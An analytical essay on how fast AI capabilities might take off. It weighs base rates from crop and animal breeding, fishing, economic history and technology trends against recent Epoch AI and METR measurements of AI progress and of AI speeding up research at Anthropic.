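Spending gives a low estimate of the gain from keeping everything that models learn. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on running its models, according to figures that Epoch AI collected. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI uses a similar share of its computing, about 40%, to run models. If a dollar spent on running a model could teach as much as a dollar spent on training, keeping everything would multiply Anthropic's learning by 6.8 ÷ 4.1, or about 1.7. If only a tenth of the training money went to final runs, and only those runs count as lasting learning, the factor would be about 17.

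The release could be much larger if it is measured in text. Language models process text in tokens, each somewhat shorter than a word. Google's products handle more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, according to eWeek's *Google I/O 2026* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second at the end of 2025. The table gives a year's learning from use as a multiple of the learning from training. It assumes that a developer trains one leading model a year on 30 trillion tokens, and that a useful token gained from use teaches as much as a token of training text.

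| Source of tokens | If every token is useful | If 1 in 100 is | If 1 in 10,000 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| World's chips, low estimate | 530 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Google's products | 1,300 | 13 | 0.13 |
| World's chips, high estimate | 21,000 | 210 | 2 |

Pope assumed that culture keeps a certain share when he calculated his factor of about 100,000 for humans, and the last column uses the same share. The largest AI figure in that column is 2. Even if every token were useful, the high estimate for the whole world would be lower than Pope's factor.

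Several of these assumptions could be far off. According to The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month*, Google's token count mostly reflects computing effort, not useful work. No company has access to all the world's conversations, and thousands of copies of a model often learn the same thing. On the other hand, a token from a hard-won solution may teach far more than a token from an average web page. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run models is more than tripling each year. If training sets stay the same size, the potential waste will grow just as quickly.

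A plausible range for the factor is therefore from almost nothing to a few hundred, but the top of the range requires both the high estimate for the world's chips and one useful token in every hundred. If the factor were ten and ability rose in proportion, one year would bring ten years' worth of progress. That would be nine years ahead of the trend, which is almost a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition. In practice, ability usually rises more slowly than the amount of training text. The estimate also ignores compounding, which could make the gains larger if each round of learning improves the next, as it did in the two games.

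More efficient learning during training may be a larger unused resource. A person who took in one token every second for 20 years would take in about 630 million tokens, roughly 1/48,000 of the 30 trillion in the assumed training set. This comparison overstates how much better people learn, since they also learn from sights and sounds and start with an evolved brain. But the ratio is the only figure here that comes close to Pope's factor, and Pope himself infers from brains that AI could learn from far less data. The commenter who doubted the importance of autonomous learning agreed that takeoff would be extremely fast if AI systems suddenly learned as efficiently as people while keeping their larger memories and longer training.

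Pope's list of what developers waste omits this, because it covers computation whose results they discard, not computation that produces too little learning. A single discovery could recover much of the missing learning at once, or hundreds of small improvements could recover it over many years. The commenter expects small improvements and sees no sign that learning methods of this kind will advance more suddenly than others.

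## How fast one process has redirected another in other cases

We can't estimate a base rate from the rise of humans alone, because it is a single case. Breeders, hunters and fishing fleets have changed what natural selection produces, and in some of these cases people measured how fast the results changed. Economic growth and the history of technology provide two larger sets of cases, though these resemble evolution less.

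### Breeding maize and foxes

In 1896, C. G. Hopkins of the University of Illinois began breeding four strains of maize, one each for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein in the kernels. In each generation, roughly the best fifth of the ears supplied the seed for the next. *Maize selection passes the century mark* calls this the longest continuous genetics experiment in higher plants, and Dudley (2007) follows it through 106 generations in *From Means to QTL*.

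The original kernels contained 4.7% oil and 10.9% protein. After 100 generations, the high-oil strain contained 20% oil and the low-oil strain 1%, while the high-protein strain contained 32% protein and the low-protein strain 4%, according to *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection*. The high-oil strain gained 0.22 percentage points of oil per generation over the first nine generations and 0.16 per generation between the 59th and the 100th. The low strains stopped responding to selection by about the 76th generation, when the low-oil strain had almost no oil left.

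Earlier selection had left the maize with plenty of genetic variation for the breeders to use. Dudley reports an estimate that the high-oil and low-oil strains differ in at least 54 genes or groups of genes, and that the high-oil version of each had a frequency of about 25% in the original maize. If these were independent, the chance that a grain of pollen carried all 54 was about one in 10³². No plant in the first field could have come close to having them all, but a century of selection and crossing brought many of them together. When the breeders reversed the direction of selection after 48 generations, most of the strains began to move back, so they had not used up their variation.

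It is hard to say how much faster this was than undisturbed evolution, because nothing was pushing the oil content of maize in any direction before Hopkins began. The high-oil strain gained about ten percentage points in its first 60 generations. If oil content would otherwise have drifted by 0.1 points in that time, breeding was 100 times as fast, and if by 0.01 points, 1,000 times as fast. A ratio like this depends more on how little was changing before than on the breeder's power.

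The Russian fox experiment has a similar problem, because it began with foxes from fur farms that had already kept them for decades, not with wild animals. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia for tameness alone. Lyudmila Trut, who later ran the experiment, reported in 1999 that 18% of pups belonged to the tamest class by the tenth generation, 35% by the twentieth, and 70 to 80% after 30 to 35 generations. Foxes in this class seek out people, whimper for attention and lick their keepers. This pace is not unusual. *Evolutionary dynamics in the Anthropocene* combines many studies of how animals lose their defences against predators, and estimates that these defences reach their lowest point after about 30 generations in domesticated animals, and later in animals living in cities or in captivity.

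The first farmers changed their crops much more slowly. Fuller (2014) finds from archaeological remains that most traits that distinguish crops from wild plants took centuries to millennia to develop, at similar rates in different parts of the world. Ears that hold on to their grain evolved faster than large seeds. These farmers mostly selected without intending to, by sowing part of what they had managed to harvest. People redirected natural selection in both cases, but Hopkins measured the trait he wanted and bred only from the best plants.

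### Hunting and fishing

Wild populations make a better comparison, because biologists have measured how fast they change both with and without human interference. Darimont, Carlson and colleagues (2009), in *Human predators outpace other agents of trait change in the wild*, studied populations that people hunt, fish or gather. On average, traits related to body size had shrunk by almost 20%, and traits such as the age of first breeding had shifted by nearly 25%. The changes were fastest where the harvest was commercial. *Will human influences on evolutionary dynamics in the wild pervade the Anthropocene?* reports that traits in 40 harvested populations changed 300% faster than in populations that faced only natural pressures, or four times the natural rate.

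A fourfold difference can still be small in absolute terms. If a trait normally changes by 0.01 standard deviations a generation, four times that is 0.04. *The pace of modern life, revisited* added 5,675 measurements to an older database, for a total of 7,338, and found only a small absolute difference in rates of change between populations that people disturb and those they do not. Harvesting still brought faster change than other kinds of disturbance, so the earlier finding about harvesting held in the larger dataset, but it does not apply to human influence in general.

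Some of the change may not be evolution. *Will human influences on evolutionary dynamics in the wild pervade the Anthropocene?* notes that the 2009 analysis did not show that the changes were genetic. When a fleet catches the biggest cod, the remaining cod are smaller on average even before any have bred, and they may also grow differently because they have more food. The geneticist Malin Pinsky and colleagues compared the genomes of Atlantic cod from before and after a century of heavy fishing. They found no clear sign of strong selection, though they could have missed small changes in a great many genes.

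| Case | What happened | Speed compared with the undisturbed process |
|---|---|---|
| Maize bred for oil | From 4.7% to about 15% oil in 60 generations | Very large, but nobody measured the undisturbed rate |
| Foxes bred for tameness | Most pups in the tamest class after 30 to 35 generations | Probably large, again without a measured rate |
| Early crops | Most traits changed over centuries to millennia | No large speed-up known |
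| Hunted and fished populations | Size-related traits down by almost 20% | About 4 times |
| All populations that people disturb | Changes of many kinds | Slightly faster in absolute terms |

### Rates fall as the interval grows

The measured size of these speed-ups also depends on how long biologists watch. Biologists often measure rates of evolution in haldanes, where one haldane is a change of one standard deviation per generation. *Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process* (Gingerich) recommends the haldane as the most efficient unit, as long as the rate is given with the length of the interval. The interval matters because biologists measure the highest rates over the shortest intervals, as *Causes and Consequences of Apparent Timescaling Across All Estimated Evolutionary Rates* (Harmon, Pennell and colleagues, 2021) reports. This is true of changes in DNA, changes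 in bodies and the formation of new species. The pattern also appears among fossils that are all very old, which suggests that it isn't just a result of evolution speeding up recently.

Much of the explanation is arithmetic, because a rate is change divided by time. If the amount of change does not depend on the time, the rate falls as the time grows. The table shows the average rate, in haldanes, for three imaginary traits that each change by half a standard deviation every generation. The first always moves in the same direction, the second moves up or down at random, and the third keeps returning to a fixed optimum, so it is never more than half a standard deviation from where it started.

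| Generations between measurements | Same direction | Random direction | Fixed optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.00005 |

De Lisle and Svensson (2025), in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*, reanalysed six datasets and found that real traits often resemble the last column. In 5,392 records of changes in vertebrate body size, the amount of change was largely unrelated to the interval over intervals shorter than about 70,000 years. They even found falling rates in records of changes within a single generation, which is too short for evolution to occur. Those records were mostly of harvested fish. They conclude that falling rates are nearly inevitable and hard to interpret, and that biologists learn more by comparing amounts of change.

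By the 61st generation of maize breeding, the gap between the high-oil and low-oil strains was 34 standard deviations of the original plants' oil content. The high-oil strain accounted for about 24 of these, so it changed by about 0.4 standard deviations per generation, or 0.4 haldanes. A wild trait that changed just as fast, but in a random direction each generation, would typically end up only three standard deviations from its starting point after 60 generations. Breeding would then appear eight times as fast over 60 generations and 100 times as fast over 10,000, even though both traits changed equally fast from one generation to the next. Much of breeders' success may therefore come from selecting in the same direction every generation.

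Comparisons between human technology and evolution usually set a few decades or centuries of invention beside millions of years of fossils, which makes evolution look slower than it was at its fastest. Human brains grew slowly on average, but that average could include periods of much faster growth followed by long pauses or reversals. A fair estimate of the speed-up requires measuring the same quantity in both processes over intervals of similar length. Of the cases above, only the harvested populations come close to providing one.

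### Hanson's eras of growth

Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, takes his base rate from the economy. He divides human history into three eras, each with its own steady rate of growth, and estimates how long world output took to double in each. For the period before farming, he uses population as a stand-in for output.

| Era | Time for output to double | Speed-up over the previous era |
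|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 225,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | 60 times |

If a fourth era began and its speed-up fell in the same range, output would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson has suggested that AI, perhaps in the form of computer copies of human brains, could bring such an era. Both earlier changes took less time than the economy had previously needed to double once. If the next change followed that pattern, it would take less than 15 years, which is fast but far slower than Yudkowsky's lower limit of a few hours.

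Both revolutions were accelerations, and neither required a sudden jump in output. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander shows a graph of British output through the Industrial Revolution and says it looks like one smooth exponential curve. Christiano can therefore cite the same two revolutions as examples of gradual change.

Hanson's pattern has two weaknesses as a base rate. First, the early figures rest on guesses about how many people were alive tens of thousands of years ago, and a single curve whose growth rate rises with the size of the economy fits this rough data about as well as separate eras do. That curve has no separate eras to count. Second, Hanson marks the start of an era by a change in the growth rate, so an invention that left growth unchanged would not count, however important it seemed at the time. It is therefore unsurprising that every new era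 grew faster than the last.

### What AI Impacts counted

AI Impacts avoids part of this problem by choosing a measure first and then looking for jumps throughout its history. For each of its 38 trends, the group collected the best performance at each date, such as the longest bridge or the fastest crossing of the Atlantic. Ten events produced large jumps that the group considers clear. They include the Pyramid of Djoser in ancient Egypt, the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, the first nuclear weapons and a superconductor discovered in 1987 that works at much higher temperatures than earlier ones.

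AI Impacts favored trends that looked likely to contain jumps, which can make jumps seem much more common than they are. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 technologies have had a jump, a true rate of 5%. People remember the dramatic ones, so the survey includes 40 of those 50 but only 85 of the other 950. Jumps then appear in 40 of the 125 surveyed technologies, or 32%, the same share AI Impacts found.

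Some of the trends also measured things that nobody was trying to improve. In 1958 an intercontinental missile set a speed record for crossing the Atlantic, but its designers were not competing with airlines. Christiano expects smooth progress only in features that people are working to improve, so a jump of this kind is not evidence against his view.

Yudkowsky objects that a survey of measures historians chose afterwards could miss jumps as well as find too many, because progress can be smooth on one measure and abrupt on another. One of his examples in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* is Bitcoin. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency had 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. But a researcher who plotted the cost of electronic payments over the same years might see no jump.

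### From a count to a forecast

Even with an agreed list of cases, a forecaster has to turn the count into a probability. One simple method starts from a uniform prior, which treats every possible frequency of jumps, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely before looking at any cases. The probability that the next case will be a jump is then:

(jumps so far + 1) ÷ (cases so far + 2)

With one jump in one case, this gives 2 ÷ 3, or 67%. With five jumps in fifty cases, it gives 6 ÷ 52, or about 12%. The forecast therefore depends on which cases the forecaster chose to count.

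| Cases counted | Jumps or accelerations | Probability for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| The rise of humans | 1 of 1 | 67% |
| Hanson's changes of era | 2 of 2 | 75% |
| AI Impacts' trends, over their whole length | 12 of 38 | 33% |
| AI Impacts' trends, in any one decade | about one per thousand years | 1% |

The last two rows come from the same survey, and both are correct. Many of the survey's trends cover centuries, so a jump at some point is fairly common (33%), while a jump in a particular decade is rare (1%). The chance is higher if a jump in any one of several measures counts. If each of 20 independent AI measures has a 1% chance of jumping within a decade, the chance that at least one will jump is 18%.

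Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem, and the couple waiting for a kitchen faced it too. A narrow class contains cases more like AI but too few to give a reliable rate, while a broad class contains plenty of cases but most have little to do with AI. Counting more cases does not solve the problem, because we must first decide whether each one belongs in the class.

The two sides in the debate over takeoff have chosen different cases. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky prefers the examples of Bitcoin, nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers, AlphaGo and the protein-shape predictor AlphaFold. Christiano prefers the farming and industrial revolutions, chess programs, computers, ships and world output. Yudkowsky had listed most of these cases in 2013 and concluded that they contradict each other too much to settle anything.

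### Pooling classes that differ

A statistical method called partial pooling partly solves the problem of choosing between a narrow class of cases and a broad one. It takes a weighted average of the two rates, with more weight on the narrow class when that class has more cases or when such classes usually differ more. The overall rate is a good guide if progress in bridges, ships and software jumps about equally often, but the few cases most like AI deserve more weight if some kinds of technology jump often and others never do.

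Suppose that 10% of all cases contain a jump. The overall rate can then count as *k* extra cases, of which 10% jumped:

(jumps in the narrow class + 0.10 × *k*) ÷ (cases in the narrow class + *k*)

*k* is 2 if the true rates of different classes typically lie about 17 percentage points from the average, and about 40 if they typically lie about 5 points from it.

| Narrow class | On its own | Pooled, if classes differ a lot (*k* = 2) | Pooled, if they differ little (*k* = 40) |
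|---|---|---|---|
| 1 jump in 1 case | 100% | 40% | 12% |
| 1 jump in 4 cases | 25% | 20% | 11% |
| 5 jumps in 50 cases | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The human case alone therefore moves a forecast from 10% to between 12% and 40%, and the uniform prior's 67% looks too high for anyone who knows that jumps are uncommon elsewhere. The forecaster still has to decide which classes to pool, and needs enough cases in several of them to estimate how much the classes differ. AI Impacts' survey could supply those cases for technologies. No similar set of cases exists for processes that produce another learner, since natural selection is the only completed example.

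Pooling also requires every case to use the same measure. The fourfold speed-up from fishing is measured in haldanes and the 250-fold speed-up from farming in doublings of world output, and neither unit can be converted into the other. If we ignore this and predict the next speed-up from the three figures of 4, 60 and 250, we get a typical value of about 40. But the three figures differ so much that the usual statistical formula gives a 95% range from about a thousandth to more than a million, so they provide almost no information about how large the next speed-up will be.

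These cases are much better evidence that a large speed-up is possible than of how often one happens. The high-oil maize passed every strain that nobody had bred for oil, and growth sped up by a large factor at least once in history. But people have rarely recorded the attempts that changed nothing. Early crops and the small overall effect of human disturbance are therefore useful as cases in which one process redirected another and no great speed-up followed.

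### Cases that observers could not have missed

The human case has a further problem that maize does not share, which philosophers call an observer selection effect. People would find themselves on a planet with intelligent life whether intelligence had evolved on one suitable planet in a hundred or on one in a million. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), by Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, examines how this affects the argument that engineers should be able to build human-level intelligence because blind evolution produced it. Yudkowsky tried to answer the same bias with his lockpickers.

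How much the effect matters depends on a dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Suppose there are a billion suitable planets, and someone thinks intelligence is equally likely to evolve on one in a hundred of them or one in a million. The first rate would produce ten million intelligent species, and the second a thousand. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. Both rates produce observers, so finding oneself among them leaves the odds even. Under the self-indication assumption, people should favour possibilities that contain more observers, which makes the odds 10,000 to 1 that intelligence evolves easily.

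Shulman and Bostrom also look for evidence that the effect cannot have distorted. Crows and octopuses, which are not our ancestors, can solve difficult problems. Humans could have evolved even if these animals had not become intelligent, so their intelligence is evidence that some steps towards intelligence are not very hard. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a simple animal that lived more than 500 million years ago. The evidence therefore covers much of the route to human intelligence, but only from that ancestor to the level that crows and octopuses have reached. It does not cover the last step to humans, which is the one in dispute.

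They asked how hard intelligence is to produce, not how suddenly it arrives. Observers could exist after a slow rise or a fast one, so the selection effect alone does not explain why the human rise was fast. It does limit what we can infer from "one jump in one case", since that count may leave out any number of planets where apes never became powerful. A milder selection effect applies to Hanson's eras, since economists are far more common in societies that industrialised. The maize, fox and fish cases avoid this problem because biologists could have recorded a failure just as easily.

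### Base rates and causal models

A base rate is useful mainly because it does not depend on a plausible story about the particular case. Almost anyone can explain why their own case will be different. Someone who starts with how often other technologies have jumped must at least say how much each special feature of AI should change that estimate. The alternative is a causal model, which divides the process into parts and predicts what each part will do.

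The Illinois maize experiment allows a rare comparison of forecasts with results, because researchers made forecasts partway through and later researchers checked them. Leng (1961), in *Predicted and Actual Responses During Long-Term Selection for Chemical Composition in Maize*, examined 12 forecasts that extended the trends in the four strains. Only two or three held. After ten generations, one researcher expected all four strains to level off soon, but three kept changing. After 50 generations, protein in the high-protein strain had not risen for about a dozen generations, so the next forecast was that it would stay at 19.5%. It reached 22.8% within ten more generations.

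Leng got better results for oil by calculating it separately for different parts of the maize kernel. Most of the oil is in the germ, the part that grows into a new plant. At the 40th generation of the high-oil strain, the germ made up 21.5% of the kernel and was 47% oil. If both figures kept rising at their past rates, they would reach 26% and 50% by the 60th generation. Oil in the germ would then make up 0.26 × 50% = 13.0% of the kernel, and oil in the rest another 1.9%.

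| Strain | Forecast from the breeders' formula | Forecast from the parts | Actual oil content |
|---|---|---|---|
| High oil | 17.2% | 14.9% | 14.8% |
| Low oil | 1.20% | 0.65% | 0.77% |

The parts also explain how selection had changed the two strains. In later generations, the high-oil strain changed mainly by growing a larger germ, and the low-oil strain by putting less oil into the germ. But Leng made these forecasts after the results were known, and for only two strains. Nobody had found a way to divide protein into parts, so the method could not be used on the strain that had behaved most surprisingly.

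That strain also shows that a constant target doesn't always bring steady progress. The breeders wanted more protein throughout, but the strain's protein content rose, stalled and rose again. In the ten generations after the 50th, it gained as much as it would have in about 19 at its earlier average pace, which put it only about nine generations ahead of its long-run trend.

Dairy farming suggests that a trait can be predicted without identifying the genes behind it. *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* (Hill, 2010) describes how breeders have predicted the merit of cattle for more than 30 years with a statistical model that assumes infinitely many genes, each with an infinitely small effect. Biologists don't believe this assumption, but the model's predictions match a very large rise in the milk yield of American cows. Predicting traits from individual stretches of DNA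 had worked much less well by 2010. Geneticists had found almost 50 stretches that affect human height, but together these explained only about 5% of the genetic variation in it.

The two results are compatible. Dairy cattle breeders keep adding new records and need to predict only a short way ahead, while the maize forecasts covered ten or more generations without correction. Leng could measure two parts and multiply them, whereas height depends on thousands of genes, most of them unknown. A causal model is therefore likely to do better when a few measurable parts account for most of the result, or when something the past trend depended on is about to change.

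Yudkowsky thinks AI is about to change the speed of the thinking behind technological progress. For decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every year and a half, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected this to continue even after machines became far more intelligent than people. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports Yudkowsky's objection that this pace depended on how fast human engineers think. Minds running a million times as fast would experience the time between Socrates and Turing in about 21 hours, and it would be strange if they still needed a year and a half for each new generation of chips. A base rate drawn from human research would then fail for a reason people could have foreseen.

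Christiano accepts that AI will speed up research, but he expects weaker versions to come first, so he thinks progress will accelerate over several years instead of jumping. The examples of maize and past economic growth can't settle the disagreement, because it is about how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next.

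## What AI's own record shows about jumps

Researchers now track AI progress closely enough to look for jumps, and one outside group has estimated how much AI is speeding up the development of new AI. Progress has clearly accelerated on tasks whose results a computer can check. The sudden rises so far equal months of earlier progress, far less than the ten years AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity.

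### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines four measures. The first, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines many tests into one score. The second is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures how long people take to complete software tasks, and a model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time for tasks at which the model has a 50% success rate. The other two are an index of mathematics tests and an index based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems.

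Epoch AI tried eight curves on each measure, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a specific date. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a given date, used the curve to predict scores over the next six months, and recorded the error. Then it added the next model to the data and repeated the test. A curve that only matches past scores does badly on this test, because the error is measured on models that were not used to fit it.

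On three of the measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines. One is for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and the other is for all earlier kinds of model. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast, so the pair includes both a jump and an acceleration. The acceleration is better established than the jump, because several smooth curves that bend upwards without a jump also predicted well.

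WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a break in the trend would be easy to miss. The three measures that did show acceleration consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and training can reward correct ones. Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

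Progress in 2025 was also a modest test of whether larger training runs produce leaps. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) found that the time horizon had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. By then companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and completed several runs much bigger than GPT-4's, but Greenblatt saw no very large jumps.

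### What the units can hide

No scale of AI ability, including these measures, has equal units. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, contrasts them with temperature, where each extra degree means the same amount of extra heat. A "leap" on one AI scale may therefore be a small step on another.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with little gain in ability, but another tenfold rise, from 30 minutes to 5 hours, takes a large gain. Leading models passed 30 minutes some time ago. Their early progress looked faster than it was, so the time horizon may understate how much they have sped up since.

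Individual scores are also very uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 5 hours and that its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of about 12 hours two and a half months later. This apparent leap could still fit the historical pace of one doubling every 210 days. At that pace, 5 hours would have become 6.4, and the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

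Measurement error affects trends less than single scores. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans and found that this changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A plausible systematic error could still shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

### One model above the line

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, looked more like a jump than any other model. Anthropic calculates its own version of Epoch's index, called AECI, partly from internal tests. Its leading models up to Opus 4.6 had followed a line that rose 13.6 points a year, and Mythos scored about 5.8 points above that line, equal to about five months of progress at the old pace. A ten-year discontinuity would have required a score 136 points above the line. GPT-5 scores only about 20 points more than Claude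 3.5 Sonnet on Epoch's public index, so ten years is a very demanding standard in a field that moves this fast.

A single high score cannot show whether the line has shifted upwards or become steeper. The table shows three possible histories, and in each one Mythos scores 5.8 points above the old line.

| What happened | Points above the old line at Mythos | Six months later | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
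| A jump, then the old pace | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Pace doubled five months before Mythos | 5.8 | 12.6 | 19.4 |
| A jump, then 1.63 times the old pace | 5.8 | 10.1 | 14.4 |

Anthropic's own estimates had this problem. It estimated that the pace had risen by a factor of 1.9 if the trend changed at Opus 4.5, but by a factor of 4.3 if it changed at Opus 4.6, which was released only two months before Mythos.

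Nine days after Mythos, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which scored only 1.0 point above the old line. Opus is a smaller family of models, so we can't infer from its score whether Mythos was a one-off or how the next model of Mythos's size would score. Nine days were also too few for Mythos to have had much effect on the research behind Opus 4.7.

### One company before and after

Later models, including some that Anthropic has not released, help separate these histories. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used them to estimate how much faster the company was improving its models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed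 data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

Anthropic was allowed to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It described these cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR also lacked unrestricted access to the unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Outsiders can therefore examine the trend in AECI, but they cannot check much of METR's explanation for it.

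The table compares the pace since October 2025 with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025, using the figures that Bot Mutiny gives.

| Estimate | New pace as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

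A pace of 1.9 means Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress, at its earlier rate, in one year. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. AECI may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to public tests less than its rivals do.

A jump followed by the old pace no longer explains the data once unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone who looks only at public models can see a jump at Mythos and no other change. There may still have been a jump, followed by faster progress. When dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data, a jump at Mythos followed by 1.63 times the old pace fitted quite well.

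METR's estimate is also a rare measurement of how much one process speeds up another. Like the studies of hunted and fished populations, it compares the rate of change in the same quantity with and without an outside influence, here over intervals of 12 and 19 months. METR's factor of about two and the fourfold factor for those populations are both much smaller than Pope's factor of 100,000 for human culture, although the units differ.

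### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls this substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) is not the explanation, and thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

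If 80% is right, AI contributes 0.72 of the extra 0.9, or about 38% of Anthropic's total progress. Its effect on the researchers must be much larger, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Cotra did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. The calculation has three steps:

1. Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If each used to supply half of it and only software speeds up, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total, since (3 + 1) ÷ (1 + 1) = 2. Cotra allows a range of two to three.
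2. Better software comes from researchers' work and from experiments, which need computing power too. If the two matter equally and experiments don't increase, a threefold gain requires nine times as much work. The range is therefore four to nine.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate is that researchers now work as if they were ten times as fast.

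Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve, which could easily be too high. The result also depends heavily on the model. Anthropic once estimated that doubling progress would take about forty times the work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a best guess of 1.75 times the progress if staff became four times as fast, and calls it very unlikely that Mythos had already made them that fast.

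Anthropic probably did run more experiments, so less of its speed-up would be due to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Quadrupling labour alone multiplies progress by only 2.1, but quadrupling research compute as well multiplies it by 4. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power, and Tadepalli calculates that counting this extra compute separately cuts AI's share of the speed-up to below half. Even if AI is also credited with those purchases because it made them worthwhile, it could not have produced the speed-up alone.

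Another explanation, which does not involve help from AI, is that Anthropic may have begun to benefit from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. After METR's report appeared, nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short comments, that the pace of OpenAI's progress had also roughly doubled around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024. Nobody credited that change to AI assistance, because AI agents were still too weak. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor about a year later. Each company has sped up once, so the two doublings do not compound into a fourfold speedup at the frontier.

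This fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025, but METR thinks AI has since become the main cause. A new training method gives a company one period of faster progress, while help from AI should keep growing as the models improve. If Anthropic's pace stays near twice the old one for another year or two, a new training method will look like the better explanation, and if the pace keeps rising, help from AI will.

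The growth rate of total AI revenue can rise even when no company's growth rate does. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing roughly three to four times a year and Anthropic's roughly ten times. As Anthropic's share of the total grew, the total's growth rate moved towards Anthropic's.

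### From tests to ordinary work

The acceleration may also be narrower than an index of tests suggests. In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present this as evidence on how far AI can speed up AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Progress on tasks with checkable answers is still exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

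These weaknesses affect how much AI can speed up AI research, because researchers spend part of their time deciding which question to pursue. Even if AI made writing code ten times as fast, those decisions could take just as long.

Technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the usual charts badly overstate what AI can do at work. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. For the same models, the time horizons at 80% success inferred from tests are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. In September 2026, the tests implied a time horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models, while the central estimates were about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

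Part of this gap may come from the 80% standard. If a quarter of staff requests are impossible or too vague, even a perfect model succeeds only 75% of the time and so has no 80% time horizon. A constant gap also wouldn't change the growth rate, since a horizon that is always 33 times too long doubles as often as the true one.

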